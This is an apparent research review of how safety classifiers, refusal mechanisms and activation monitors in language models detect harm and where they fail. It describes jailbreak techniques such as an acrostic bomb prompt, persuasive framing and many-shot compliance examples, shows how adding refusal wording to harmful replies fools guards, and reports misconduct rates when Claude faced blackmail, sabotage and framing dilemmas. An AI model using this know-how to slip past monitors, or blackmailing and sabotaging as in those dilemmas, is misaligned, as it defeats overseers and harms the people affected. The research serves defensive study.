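Nandwana and colleagues designed Roblox Guard to take a policy as input along with the text, so that it could adapt to new rules. When it was trained without the examples that language models had written and labelled based on Roblox's policy, its F1 on the benchmark fell to 20.3 (last row of the table). That is between the scores of WildGuard and NemoGuard and far below those of ShieldGemma and GPT-4o. Most of Roblox Guard's advantage came from training on the policy it was later tested on, which suggests that giving it the rules as input was not enough.

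Written rules helped more in *RSafe*. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to reason step by step about whether a text violated any of the listed categories, rewarding it for correct final answers. They tested it on the test portion of WildGuardMix, which they had left out of training. F1 was 77.2 with the model's usual categories and rose to 82.3, without retraining, when they gave it the dataset's own categories.

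On disguised prompts, F1 rose from 66.8 to 71.7 but accuracy rose only from 77.9% to 79.1%, so false alarms on harmless prompts must have increased too. On plainly worded prompts, accuracy rose from 87.1% to 91.1%, with almost no sign of more false alarms.

Zheng and colleagues also give an example of a harm outside a guard's categories. A user asks how to live secretly in an abandoned ski lodge without paying rent. ShieldGemma, which covers dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual content, did not flag the request. AEGIS labels it unsafe, as criminal planning.

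The same pattern appears in *Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark built from the safety policies of several platforms and industries. On Instagram's rules, guards averaged an F1 of 71.5 for hate speech but 27.3 for misrepresenting one's identity. Across all the policies, precision (the share of flagged inputs that are unsafe) was consistently much higher than recall (the share of unsafe inputs that are flagged). A guard that detects some harms and otherwise defaults to "safe" would produce this result, but so would a strict threshold for flagging.

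### Harm that the wording only implies

An experiment with robot instructions makes it easier to separate the classifier's threshold from its knowledge. Karne and Balaji (*What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, 2026) took five ordinary kitchen tasks and wrote harmful reasons for doing them. In one case, a user asks a robot to turn on the stove because a cat likes to sit there. Different versions of the request imply that the user intends to burn the cat, state that the cat will be burned, or announce the intention outright. A harmless control gives an innocent reason for the same task.

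Karne and Balaji tested three guards on 51 such reasons. They first set each guard's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat. They then recalibrated the threshold so that each guard flagged one of 71 harmless robot instructions.

| Guard and calibration | Implied harm flagged | Stated harm flagged | Announced harm flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, chat prompts | 6% | 33% | 92% |
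| Llama Guard 3, robot instructions | 27% | 84% | 98% |
| WildGuard, chat prompts | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| WildGuard, robot instructions | 33% | 53% | 100% |
| Qwen3Guard, chat prompts | 0% | 2% | 94% |
| Qwen3Guard, robot instructions | 4% | 14% | 100% |
| Human annotators | 82% | 96% | 100% |

No guard flagged a harmless control at either threshold, while the annotators judged 10% of the controls harmful. The annotators recognised most of the implied harm, so ambiguity explains only a small part of the guards' misses. Neither of the two robot models tested provided a second check. One completed at least 95% of the harmful tasks at every level, about as often as it completed the controls. The other failed whenever the instruction included a full sentence of explanation, even a harmless one.

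WildGuard's scores ranked implied harm above the harmless controls with an AUROC of 0.95, although its results at the chat threshold suggest it has no concept of implied harm. The AUROC was 0.84 for Llama Guard and 0.74 for Qwen3Guard. The guards had detected something relevant, but too weakly to cross the threshold. This matches the earlier calculation, in which an unfamiliar phrasing activated a harm feature at half strength and the request still passed.

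Recalibrating the guards fixed many of the misses for stated harm, but catching most implied harm took a much looser threshold. Karne and Balaji let each guard flag seven of the 71 harmless instructions, or about 10%. The share of implied-harm runs in which the robot finished the task without a flag then fell to 13% for WildGuard, 33% for Qwen3Guard and 62% for Llama Guard. At that setting, Qwen3Guard also flagged 13 of the 51 harmless controls, WildGuard five and Llama Guard two.

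These rates are uncertain because each threshold depends on only a few of the 71 instructions. The harmful and harmless reasons also differ enough in vocabulary that a simple word-counting classifier trained on them had an AUROC of 0.97 for implied harm on unseen tasks. The guards' rankings may therefore partly reflect words that are more common in the harmful versions.

### Refusal wording as evidence of safety

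A guard may also miss harm because it has learned a false sign of safety. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) identifies the wording of refusals as one such sign. Developers often collect safe replies from models that refuse harmful requests and unsafe replies from models that comply, so refusals and harmful content almost never occur together in the training data.

In WildGuardMix, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labeled "harmless". In GR-Train, another dataset for guards, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful". A guard can therefore fit the data by treating an apology or a refusal as proof that the whole reply is safe, even if the reply also contains harmful material.

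Feng, Zang and colleagues tested nine guards by adding refusal wording to harmful replies without removing the harmful content. They counted how often a guard's verdict changed from harmful to harmless, and repeated the test with neutral sentences. The table gives the share of all harmful replies for which at least one of three added sentences changed the verdict.

| Guard | Training data | Changed by refusal wording | Changed by neutral wording |
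|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | AEGIS 2.0 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Reasoning 4B | Derived from AEGIS 2.0 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard had originally caught 67.4% of these harmful replies, so the refusal wording reversed more than half of its correct verdicts. The wording acted as evidence for "safe" that outweighed the evidence of harm, as fine detail did for the image detector that classified FLUX fakes as photographs. These "safe" verdicts were not a default, since the harmful content was still there and WildGuard had already detected it.

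The guards trained on AEGIS data were barely affected. AEGIS 2.0 added 5,200 safe replies that did more than refuse, for example by explaining a danger or suggesting an alternative. This probably made refusal wording less useful as a shortcut, though the guards differ in other ways too. Of the three training options, AEGIS gave LEG the most false alarms on XSTest, so a dataset can represent harmless replies well and still lack enough harmless prompts that look dangerous.

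The shortcut also affected Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, whose developers have not disclosed their training data. Smaller models were generally more vulnerable than larger ones from the same family. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that makes the same assumption explicit, with an optional rule that marks a reply safe whenever the guard predicts a refusal.

Feng, Zang and colleagues reduced the problem without retraining the guards by suppressing a small set of components in each one that contributed to the shortcut. Across seven guards, the average share of harmful replies with a reversed verdict fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. The guards still recognised genuine refusals about as well as before, so recognising a refusal and treating it as proof of safety depend on at least partly different components.

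## Refusal in chat models: judging harm and deciding to refuse

A chat model also sorts requests into safe and unsafe when it decides whether to refuse, but its decision appears only in the words of its reply. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that a model can refuse a request that its activations group with harmless ones, or answer one that they group with harmful ones.

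### How refusal training makes answering the default

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then fine-tune it on examples of good replies. When the request is harmful, the example reply is a refusal, which often opens with a stock phrase. Further training usually rewards refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones.

If the model always chooses the more probable opening, it refuses when

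ln(p_refuse / p_answer) > 0,

where p_refuse is the probability that the reply opens with a refusal and p_answer the probability that it opens with an answer. As in the earlier worked example, this score can be split into a bias and evidence from the request. Most requests in fine-tuning are harmless, so the bias probably favours answering, and the model needs evidence of harm before it refuses.

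In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied refusals in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They approximated the model with a network of more interpretable features, mapped how those features influenced a reply, and tested the map by changing features in the original model. Features for particular dangers, such as backdoors in software, fed into general "harmful request" features, which promoted a refusal. Claude would write an advertisement for bleach or ammonia alone, but refused to advertise cleaning with both because the mixture produces a toxic gas.

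A jailbreak shows what happens when this evidence is missing. The prompt hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of a phrase and asked how to make one. Claude wrote out the word and began to answer, and refused only in its next sentence. When it wrote "bomb", the two most relevant harm features were only about 30% and 10% as strong as on a direct request. Strongly activating a "make a bomb" feature at that point could make Claude refuse at once. Claude had begun answering by default because it had not yet connected the bomb with the request for instructions.

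*Base LLMs refuse too* tested three models before chat fine-tuning and found that they refused 48% of harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Fine-tuning strengthened a tendency that these models already had. The test identified refusals by stock phrases such as "I cannot", so it may have missed some. We would also need the models' refusal rate on harmless requests to tell whether their default class was harmful or harmless.

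### Declining to answer about unfamiliar names

Lindsey and colleagues also found a case in which Claude appears to decline by default. Asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him. A group of "can't answer" features promoted this reply. Features that respond to almost any conversation between a user and the assistant activated this group, which suggests the group is normally on.

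When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and Claude answered "Basketball". To test this explanation, the researchers activated the known-answer features on the question about Batkin, and Claude named a seemingly random sport. Suppressing the same features on the question about Jordan sometimes made Claude express uncertainty.

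The mechanism can also fail when a name is familiar but the answer is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a well-known paper that he did not write. Some of the known-name and known-answer features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made Claude decline to answer.

In the report's terms, Claude recognises what it knows, and "can't answer" is the residual class. That default applies to missing facts, while Claude refuses a dangerous request only after the harm features described above activate. The same model can therefore decline by default when it lacks knowledge and answer by default when it finds no sign of harm. A test that counts every apology as a safety refusal would confuse missing knowledge with recognised harm. For example, Claude might decline to give an unknown person's home address because it does not know the address,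 without having recognised a threat to privacy.

The evidence that Claude declines by default is also incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make Claude decline the question about Jordan, and the interventions that succeeded needed much stronger activations than the original prompts produced. The researchers' method gave them satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those.

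*Abstention Geometry* reports a related separation in Llama 3.1 8B. The model represents whether a question has an answer separately from whether it will decline to answer.

### Harmfulness and refusal at two points in a prompt

In chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families, Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the full prompt, which includes the markers the chat software adds to close the user's turn. They chose these positions because the models refused far fewer harmful requests when the closing markers were removed.

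At each position, the researchers found the clusters formed by harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it answered. They then looked at requests where the model had made a mistake. One way they measured which cluster a request resembled was

s = cos(h, C_harmful) − cos(h, C_harmless),

where h is the request's activations, each C represents one of the clusters, and cos measures how closely two directions align. A positive s means that the request is more similar to the refused harmful requests.

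| The model's mistake | Similar cluster at the end of the request | Similar cluster at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Answers a harmful request | Refused harmful requests | Answered harmless requests |
| Refuses a harmless request | Answered harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

The activations therefore grouped requests mainly by harmfulness at the end of the request and by the model's decision whether to refuse at the end of the prompt. This suggests that some false refusals happen after the model has correctly represented a request as harmless, so a better concept of harm might not fix them.

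The clusters alone do not prove this. The model could recompute whether a request is harmful between the two positions and get it wrong, which would also produce the pattern in the last column. Harmful requests may also share wording whether or not the model answers them, so the clusters at the end of the request could partly reflect the kinds of shortcuts found in harmful-prompt probes.

### Steering along the two directions

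To test whether the two signals had different effects, Zhao and colleagues computed a direction for each. The harmfulness direction ran from the average harmless request to the average harmful one, measured at the end of the request. They measured the refusal direction at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was about 0.1, where 1 would mean they were identical.

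They then steered the models by adding one of these directions to the activations:

h′ = h + αv,

where v is the direction and α sets its strength. Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests. To find out whether the directions did so for different reasons, the researchers asked a model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Their examples show the pattern:

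| Request | Steering | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | None | No |
| Make a cake | Towards harmfulness | Certainly |
| Make a cake | Towards refusal | No |
| Make a bomb | None | Certainly |
| Make a bomb | Away from harmfulness | No |
| Make a bomb | Towards refusal | No |

Steering towards harmfulness made the model refuse a request for a cake recipe, and made it answer "Certainly" when asked whether the request was harmful. A direction that only promoted negative words would not do both, so this is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects how the model assesses harm.

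The evidence about the refusal direction is harder to interpret. When Zhao and colleagues steer the model towards refusal, it still answers "No" about the cake, so they conclude that its assessment of harm is unchanged. But the answer would also stay "No" if steering only made the model more likely to say that word, whatever its assessment. The bomb example supports this simpler explanation, since steering towards refusal changed a correct "Certainly" to "No".

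Zhao and colleagues confirmed, in reply to a reader, that their "refusal rate" in this test was the rate of answering "No". They said the direction elicits refusal words and left open whether models represent declining as something more than those words. Repeating the test with "No" meaning harmful would help separate the explanations, but in either case the refusal direction does not behave like a measure of harm.

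The distinction also helps explain jailbreaks. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed strong. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also barely changed its harmfulness signal. They used this signal to build the detector Latent Guard, which the next section examines. But some attacks may affect both signals, since *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks suppress both before the model starts its reply. It proposes a fine-tuning method that links the two more closely.

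### Four abilities that researchers can separate

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for separate abilities in a model's weights. They identified weights that helped a model write harmful replies, set them to zero, and tested what the model could still do.

For each weight W, they calculated

I = W × ∂L/∂W,

where L is the loss on a harmful reply. Setting W to zero changes the loss by approximately −I. A weight with a negative I therefore helps the model produce the reply, because removing it increases the loss. The researchers selected the most negative weights but spared any that were also important for ordinary tasks.

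Removing only about 0.0005–0.001% of the weights, or roughly 40,000–80,000 in an eight-billion-parameter model, greatly reduced harmful replies. Under an attack that translated harmful requests into other languages and added a role-play instruction, Llama 3.1 8B's average harmfulness score fell from 0.238 to 0.001 out of 1. The effect was weaker against a prompt with 256 invented examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, where the score fell from 0.425 to 0.239.

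The researchers also tested whether different harms depended on the same weights. They selected weights using one category, such as malware, removed them, and tested the model on another, such as hate speech, after excluding requests that belonged to both. Removing the weights for any one category substantially reduced harmful replies in the others. The sets of weights for different harms overlapped, but they shared almost nothing with the weights for answering trivia questions.

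This is strong evidence that models use some common machinery to write different kinds of harmful text. It is weaker evidence for a common way of recognising harm, because Orgad and colleagues found that these abilities were largely separate. They compared four:

| Ability | What the researchers asked the model to do | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Generating | Carry out a harmful request | How harmful and useful the reply was |
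| Refusing | Respond to the same request | How often it used refusal phrases |
| Explaining | Analyse why the request was harmful | The quality of the explanation |
| Detecting | Say whether a request was harmful | Accuracy on harmful and harmless requests |

The sets of weights for the four abilities had little overlap. Removing the weights for generating harmful replies left the other three abilities mostly intact, and removing the weights for refusal left the model able to generate harmful replies. A model that fails to refuse a harmful request may therefore still be able to detect the harm.

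After the researchers removed the generation weights, the models also often refused to explain or detect harm. They could still do both when the researchers got past the refusals by supplying the first few words of an answer. Orgad and colleagues describe refusal as a gate and a natural fallback. The altered models also refused more harmless questions about financial advice, so some of the removed weights had probably been suppressing refusal. A model that normally answers can therefore start refusing by default, at least near sensitive subjects, without losing its ability to recognise harm.

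### How many directions does harm need?

A model with a single internal signal for harm could more easily recognise unfamiliar kinds of harm. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) looked for such a signal by training linear probes for 55 kinds of harm, including employment scams, racial hate and weapons. Each probe's weights give a direction in the model's activations.

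They measured how many dimensions these directions needed by computing their effective rank. For singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which measure how much of the variation lies along each independent direction, this is the smallest m for which

(σ₁² + … + σ_m²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ τ.

In all but one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the total (τ = 0.95).

A single general concept of harm could explain this result, but so could the choice of training data. Each category had ten harmful prompts, and the harmless examples were ten prompts from Alpaca. If all the harmful prompts differed from the Alpaca prompts in the same way, perhaps in style, every probe would learn that difference.

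A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose each of the 55 directions has a common part of length 5, which reflects the difference between the datasets, and its own part of length 1, at right angles to all the others. The common direction then accounts for

(55 × 5² + 1) / (55 × 5² + 55) = 1,376 / 1,430 ≈ 96%.

The effective rank would be 1 even though the category-specific parts had nothing in common. In OLMo 3 7B, for example, a direction computed from harmful and Alpaca prompts separates the two sets well even near the start of training, before the model could have learned much about harm.

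Another reason for caution is that the probes' average accuracy fell from 0.90 on familiar data to 0.65 on new data, which combined harmful HarmBench prompts with harmless school mathematics problems. With Qwen2 7B, the combined probes labelled much of HarmBench safe, as a classifier that defaults to "safe" would. The mathematics problems are also unlike harmful requests, so they do not test whether the probes can recognise harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

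Shah and colleagues showed that the common direction affected behaviour by steering Llama away from it, which reduced the success rate of one automated jailbreak from 94% to 50%. But when they removed each probe's direction and trained new probes, the new probes were also accurate, so no single direction held all the information that separated the classes.

Other findings suggest a mixture of general and specific signals. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied between kinds of harm, while refusal directions were more consistent. Throughout OLMo's training, the directions for different harms stay related but distinct, and the direction for privacy violations is the furthest from the rest. Refusal may also have more than one direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) identified several that work independently.

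Lindsey and colleagues found very few refusal features when they trained their interpretable features only on pretraining text. They suggest that a model learns about many separate harms in pretraining, and that fine-tuning then connects them to general features for harmful requests.

Orgad and colleagues looked for a related change in successive versions of OLMo 3 7B. After pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, removing the harmful-generation weights reduced harmful replies mainly by making the model refuse. After preference training, which teaches a model to favour better replies over worse ones, removing the weights reduced harmful replies even when the researchers disabled refusal. Alignment training therefore seems to make harmful generation easier to separate from other abilities. Later versions also had more training of other kinds, so the comparison does not isolate the cause, and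 the researchers did not test whether recognition of harm became more general.

### Does the refusal direction track the form of a request?

The refusal direction may instead mainly track the form of a request. Benchmarks of harmful requests contain many direct instructions, such as "Write a tutorial", so a direction computed from them could separate instructions from other sentences. This would explain why rewording a harmful request as a description sometimes avoids a refusal.

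The direct evidence for this reading is informal. In tests on several small models, changing a command into a statement moved the activations along one such direction far more than changing a harmless subject into a harmful one did. But that direction came from pairs of stock phrases such as "I can't" and "Of course", which differ in style as well as meaning, and it may not be the one that controls refusals.

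The form of a request cannot fully explain the refusals themselves. Claude responds differently to requests for advertisements for bleach, for ammonia and for both together, even though the requests have the same form, so the difference depends on their contents. Zhao and colleagues' models also assessed requests to make a cake and to make a bomb differently, although those requests share a form too.

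Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, found that a refusal direction computed in one language also works in others. The direction is therefore unlikely to depend on particular English phrases. The finding is weaker evidence that the direction doesn't depend on form at all, because an instruction usually remains an instruction after translation.

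The form of a request may well contribute to the directions researchers compute, as it does to some probes, but the evidence does not support it as the main basis for refusal. A stronger test would compute a refusal direction from requests a model actually refuses and requests it actually answers, then compare commands, questions and statements about both harmful and harmless subjects.

### Teaching examples and teaching reasons

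How developers train a model also affects how well its safe behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. These dilemmas test whether the model declines to commit a harmful act itself, which is a broader decision than whether to refuse a user's request.

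Earlier safety training for Claude consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think this left a gap, and that Claude fell back on patterns from pretraining when acting as an agent. To fill the gap, they tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of examples. The table gives the model's average misconduct rate across the three kinds of dilemma.

| Added training | Amount of text | Misconduct |
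|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the replies | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of the right action in very similar situations helped only a little. Adding reasons to the replies helped much more. The advice data had the same effect as 28 times as much text about similar dilemmas, even though in the advice data the model was advising a user instead of making a decision itself.

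Training on cases similar to the test improved test scores but did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits. The model trained on ethical advice did better in the audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included dilemmas similar to the test, almost never committed blackmail on the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training data.

The quality of the advice mattered as well as its subject. The researchers had Claude draft the replies and then rewrite them to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. When they skipped the rewriting, misconduct was 19%, close to the rate with no added training. This supports the view that the explanations helped, although rewriting may have improved the replies in other ways too.

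More varied training formats also helped. The researchers added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to existing training conversations with harmful requests, leaving the requests unchanged. The tools were useless for the requests, but the model's behaviour in the dilemmas improved faster during training. Its earlier safe behaviour had evidently depended partly on the chat format. Similarly, some guard models detected harm in conversations but missed it in agents' tool logs.

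These results show that safe behaviour learned in training can extend to unfamiliar situations, but they do not establish that Claude acquired a general concept of harm. The misconduct rate counts only harmful actions, so a model that also declined legitimate ones could score equally well. Matched pairs of dilemmas would test whether a model does this. For instance, one version might require the model to report an employee's misconduct through the proper channel, while the other gives it the chance to use the same information for blackmail.

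## Activation monitors compared with the model's own refusals

Zhao and colleagues built Latent Guard to catch requests that a model answers even though their activations cluster with those of harmful requests. It needs very little extra computation, because the model computes the activations anyway, and it finishes before the model begins its reply. In their tests, it generally matched or beat the guard model Llama Guard 3 8B. On harmful requests that had got past Qwen2 through persuasive wording, Latent Guard classified 75% correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

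An activation monitor is useful only if it catches harm that the model doesn't already refuse. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tests 38 "readers", methods that turn activations into a harm score, on 15 open chat models. It treats each model's own refusals as a detector and checks whether the readers catch more harmful prompts with the same number of false alarms.

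### How Latent Guard scores a request

Latent Guard starts from 100 harmful requests that the model refused and 100 harmless ones that it answered. It averages each group's activations at every layer. The score for a new request is the cosine comparison from the previous section, averaged over the layers:

score = (1/(L + 1)) Σ [cos(h_ℓ, μ⁺_ℓ) − cos(h_ℓ, μ⁻_ℓ)],

where the sum runs over layers 0 to L, h_ℓ is the request's activations at layer ℓ, and μ⁺_ℓ and μ⁻_ℓ are the averages for the harmful and harmless groups. Latent Guard flags the request if the score is zero or higher. If a model had three layers with differences of −0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, the score would be 0.02 and Latent Guard would flag the request.

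In the 200 examples, the model refused every harmful request and answered every harmless one. The score could therefore reflect how harmful a request is or how inclined the model is to refuse it.

### A judgment of the request or a plan to refuse

Mishra and colleagues describe the score that a monitor on model m gives to a request x as a mixture:

s_m(x) = a_m J_m(x) + b_m P_m(x) + ε.

J is a judgment of the request, based on features such as its topic and what it asks for. P represents the model's plan and rises with its probability of refusing. The weights a and b determine how much J and P contribute, and ε is the remainder. Researchers cannot measure a and b directly, because the model's plan depends on many of the same features as J.

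A monitor whose score mostly follows the model's plan to refuse can still catch more harmful requests than the refusals do, because the score can be high when the model came close to refusing but answered. But it cannot catch a harmful request that the model is entirely willing to answer, and it will flag harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses. Mishra and colleagues call a monitor "faithful" if its score mostly follows the model's judgment of harm. A faithful monitor can still be inaccurate, for example if that judgment depends on superficial wording.

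### Testing scores on requests where models disagree

Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so high accuracy does not show whether a score follows the judgment or the plan. Mishra and colleagues therefore used requests that one model refused and another answered. For models A and B, let π_AB be the AUROC of A's score for predicting A's refusals on these requests, and π_BA the same for B. The disagreement statistic is

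Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1.

In this invented example, A refuses two requests that B answers, and B refuses two that A answers:

| Request | Refused by | Shared score | A's own score | B's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 | A | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 3 | B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 4 | B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Pairing each request that A refused with each one it answered gives four pairs. The shared score ranks the refused request higher in three of them, so π_AB is 0.75. B refused the requests that A answered, and vice versa, so π_BA is 0.25 and Π is 0. Π is 0 for any shared score, because every pair it ranks correctly for A is ranked wrongly for B. With the models' own scores, both AUROCs are 1 and Π is 1.

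In practice, scores that follow the model's plan have a Π well below 1. As a reference, Mishra and colleagues used the probability that a model's reply would begin with a typical refusal word, which had a Π of 0.45–0.49. On 1,048 harmful and harmless prompts, Latent Guard's median Π was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 at the end of the prompt, just before the reply. This supports Zhao and colleagues' finding that activations mainly reflect harmfulness at the end of the request and the decision to refuse at the end of the prompt. At the end of the prompt, the link to the decision appeared only in layers from about 40–50% of the model's depth onward.

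A low Π does not prove that a score follows a judgment, because Π would also be 0 if all the models shared the same tendency to refuse. Even at the end of the request, the scores for six of the 15 models partly tracked those models' own false refusals.

Llorente-Saguer provides separate evidence that models represent harm apart from refusal. The harm direction worked almost equally well after developers had removed the refusal direction from the models, with AUROCs within 0.003 of those for the ordinary versions. However, these tests used plainly worded benchmark requests, so the direction could still have depended on wording.

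Zhao and colleagues saw fewer refusals when they removed the closing markers. Mishra and colleagues repeated the test with 18 models and found that refusals dropped because most replies had become incoherent. For Llama 3 8B, the number of harmful requests counted as accepted rose from 39 to 226, but the share of these that the model actually complied with fell from 88% to 10%.

### Rewording requests to disguise their class

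Mishra and colleagues assembled 2,248 reworded prompts to test the readers on unfamiliar text. The rewording made harmful requests look less harmful or harmless ones look more harmful, but each prompt kept its original label.

| Type of prompt | Label | Number | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface rewording | Harmful | 662 | Slang, dialect, misspellings, technical terms or question form |
| Persuasive framing | Harmful | 750 | An argument that makes the request seem legitimate |
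| Jailbreak | Harmful | 300 | A disguise based on known jailbreak tactics |
| Jailbreak | Harmless | 300 | The same kinds of disguise around a harmless request |
| Alarming wording | Harmless | 236 | One or two words changed to sound violent or criminal |

The prompts in the last group are new, and the rest come from existing benchmarks. A language model made the new prompts by rewriting ordinary instructions, and a second model checked that the meaning had not changed. One prompt asks for synonyms for "happy" that the user can "murder" in an essay. The researchers read only ten pairs of original and rewritten instructions themselves, and they thought roughly two of the rewrites were weak.

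On held-out prompts in their original wording, the activation monitors had AUROCs of at least 0.998. A word-count classifier reached 0.96–0.98, so the methods differed little on familiar data.

### Results with equal numbers of false alarms

The models refused a median of 4.5% of the harmless reworded prompts. For each model, Mishra and colleagues set every reader's threshold so that the reader flagged as many harmless prompts as the model had refused, then counted how many harmful prompts each reader caught.

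The readers were compared with classifiers that use only the text. The word-count classifier, TF-IDF, counts single words and word pairs and gives more weight to rarer ones. The sentence-embedding classifiers use a small language model to turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. In the table, these classifiers and the two probes were trained on the same 2,000 examples per class, and the figures are medians over the 15 models.

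| Detector | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | Not applicable | 32.1% |
| Latent Guard, end of the request | 0.62 | 22.5% |
| Latent Guard, end of the prompt | 0.78 | 43.9% |
| Linear probe, end of the request | 0.81 | 31.5% |
| Small neural-network probe, end of the request | 0.81 | 36.0% |
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Sentence embeddings, linear classifier | 0.79 | 32.7% |
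| Sentence embeddings, small neural network | 0.81 | 34.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.81 | 39.5% |

Latent Guard, applied to the activations at the end of the request, caught fewer harmful prompts than the model's own refusals in 13 models and clearly more in none. The same formula, with the same 200 examples, beat the refusals in 12 models when applied to the activations at the end of the prompt. The median of its gains in each model was 7.4 percentage points, which differs from the gap between the medians in the table.

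The probes did much better than Latent Guard at the end of the request, but only about as well as the sentence-embedding classifiers. So for this mixture of prompts, most of the information the probes used was probably available from the text alone.

The false-alarm rate largely explains why Latent Guard had looked better in the original tests. Mishra and colleagues also set the thresholds on ordinary harmless prompts. The linear probe then flagged 72% of the persuasively framed harmful requests that the models had answered, and 79% of the jailbreaks. But it also flagged 35% of the harmless reworded prompts, and Latent Guard flagged 30%, so the high recall came partly from treating unusual text as harmful.

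Latent Guard's default on disguised requests also varied between models. The table gives its errors at its original threshold on the harmful and harmless jailbreak prompts:

| Model whose activations Latent Guard read | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 80% | 3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 58% | 36% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 11% | 79% |

The method mostly labelled disguised requests safe in Qwen3 32B and unsafe in Gemma 3 12B. In all 15 models, its two error rates added up to between 78% and 96%, compared with 50% for Llama Guard 3 and 100% for random guessing. Changing the method's threshold would mostly trade one error for the other.

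Jev, a commercial classifier that is given a written definition of harm, did much better on these prompts. It had an AUROC of 0.90 and caught 66.8% of the harmful prompts with the same number of false alarms. However, its developer has not published its size or training data. Persuasive framing also reversed its verdict on 46% of the requests it had flagged when they were worded plainly.

### Why the reading just before the reply does better

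Latent Guard's advantage at the end of the prompt seems to come mostly from measuring how close the model is to refusing. Mishra and colleagues built several refusal directions, such as the difference between a model's average activations for requests it refused and for requests it answered. At the end of the prompt, these directions caught 40–45% of the harmful prompts, about as many as Latent Guard.

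More training on harm labels made these probes worse. With 100 examples per class, a linear probe beat the model's own refusals by a median of 8.2 percentage points. With 2,000 per class, it fell 2.5 points below them, and its Π dropped from 0.25 to 0.12. If the first probe had succeeded by judging harm, training on more labeled examples should have improved it.

The same pattern appeared across all 38 readers. Those with a Π of at least 0.25 beat the refusals by 4–10 points, while those with a Π of 0.18 or less gained at most 3 points. No reader had a Π between 0.18 and 0.25. The 38 results are not independent, though, because the readers shared methods and training data.

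An audit of the replies suggests that the monitor's gain over the model's own refusals is smaller than it looks. If a model refuses 30 of 100 harmful prompts, and a monitor flags 28 of those and 12 of the rest, the monitor catches ten more than the refusals do. Any such gain depends on prompts that the model seems to have answered. Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as an answer if it contained no phrase from a list of stock refusals. A language model then checked 135 of these "answers" to harmful prompts and found that only 13 gave harmful help.

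Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in different words. For instance, when asked for statistics showing that blondes are less intelligent, Qwen3 8B said there was no credible evidence for this. If Latent Guard flagged that prompt, the flag would count as catching harm the model had missed, even though the model had effectively refused.

The audit covered a general sample of answers from three models, not specifically those that Latent Guard flagged. Mishra and colleagues also read the openings of 12 flagged answers. Two were refusals, about half were hedged or sanitised, and three or four complied outright, including a fake news report predicting an earthquake in Tokyo. Latent Guard catches some real failures, but the study does not show how many. Better labels would also raise the refusals' catch rate, so the readers at the end of the request would compare less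 well with refusals.

Latent Guard's results on the prompt about murdering synonyms differed between the two positions. Llama 3 8B answered the prompt, and Latent Guard flagged it only at the end of the request, apparently because of the word "murder". Gemma 3 12B wrongly refused it, and Latent Guard made the same mistake only at the end of the prompt.

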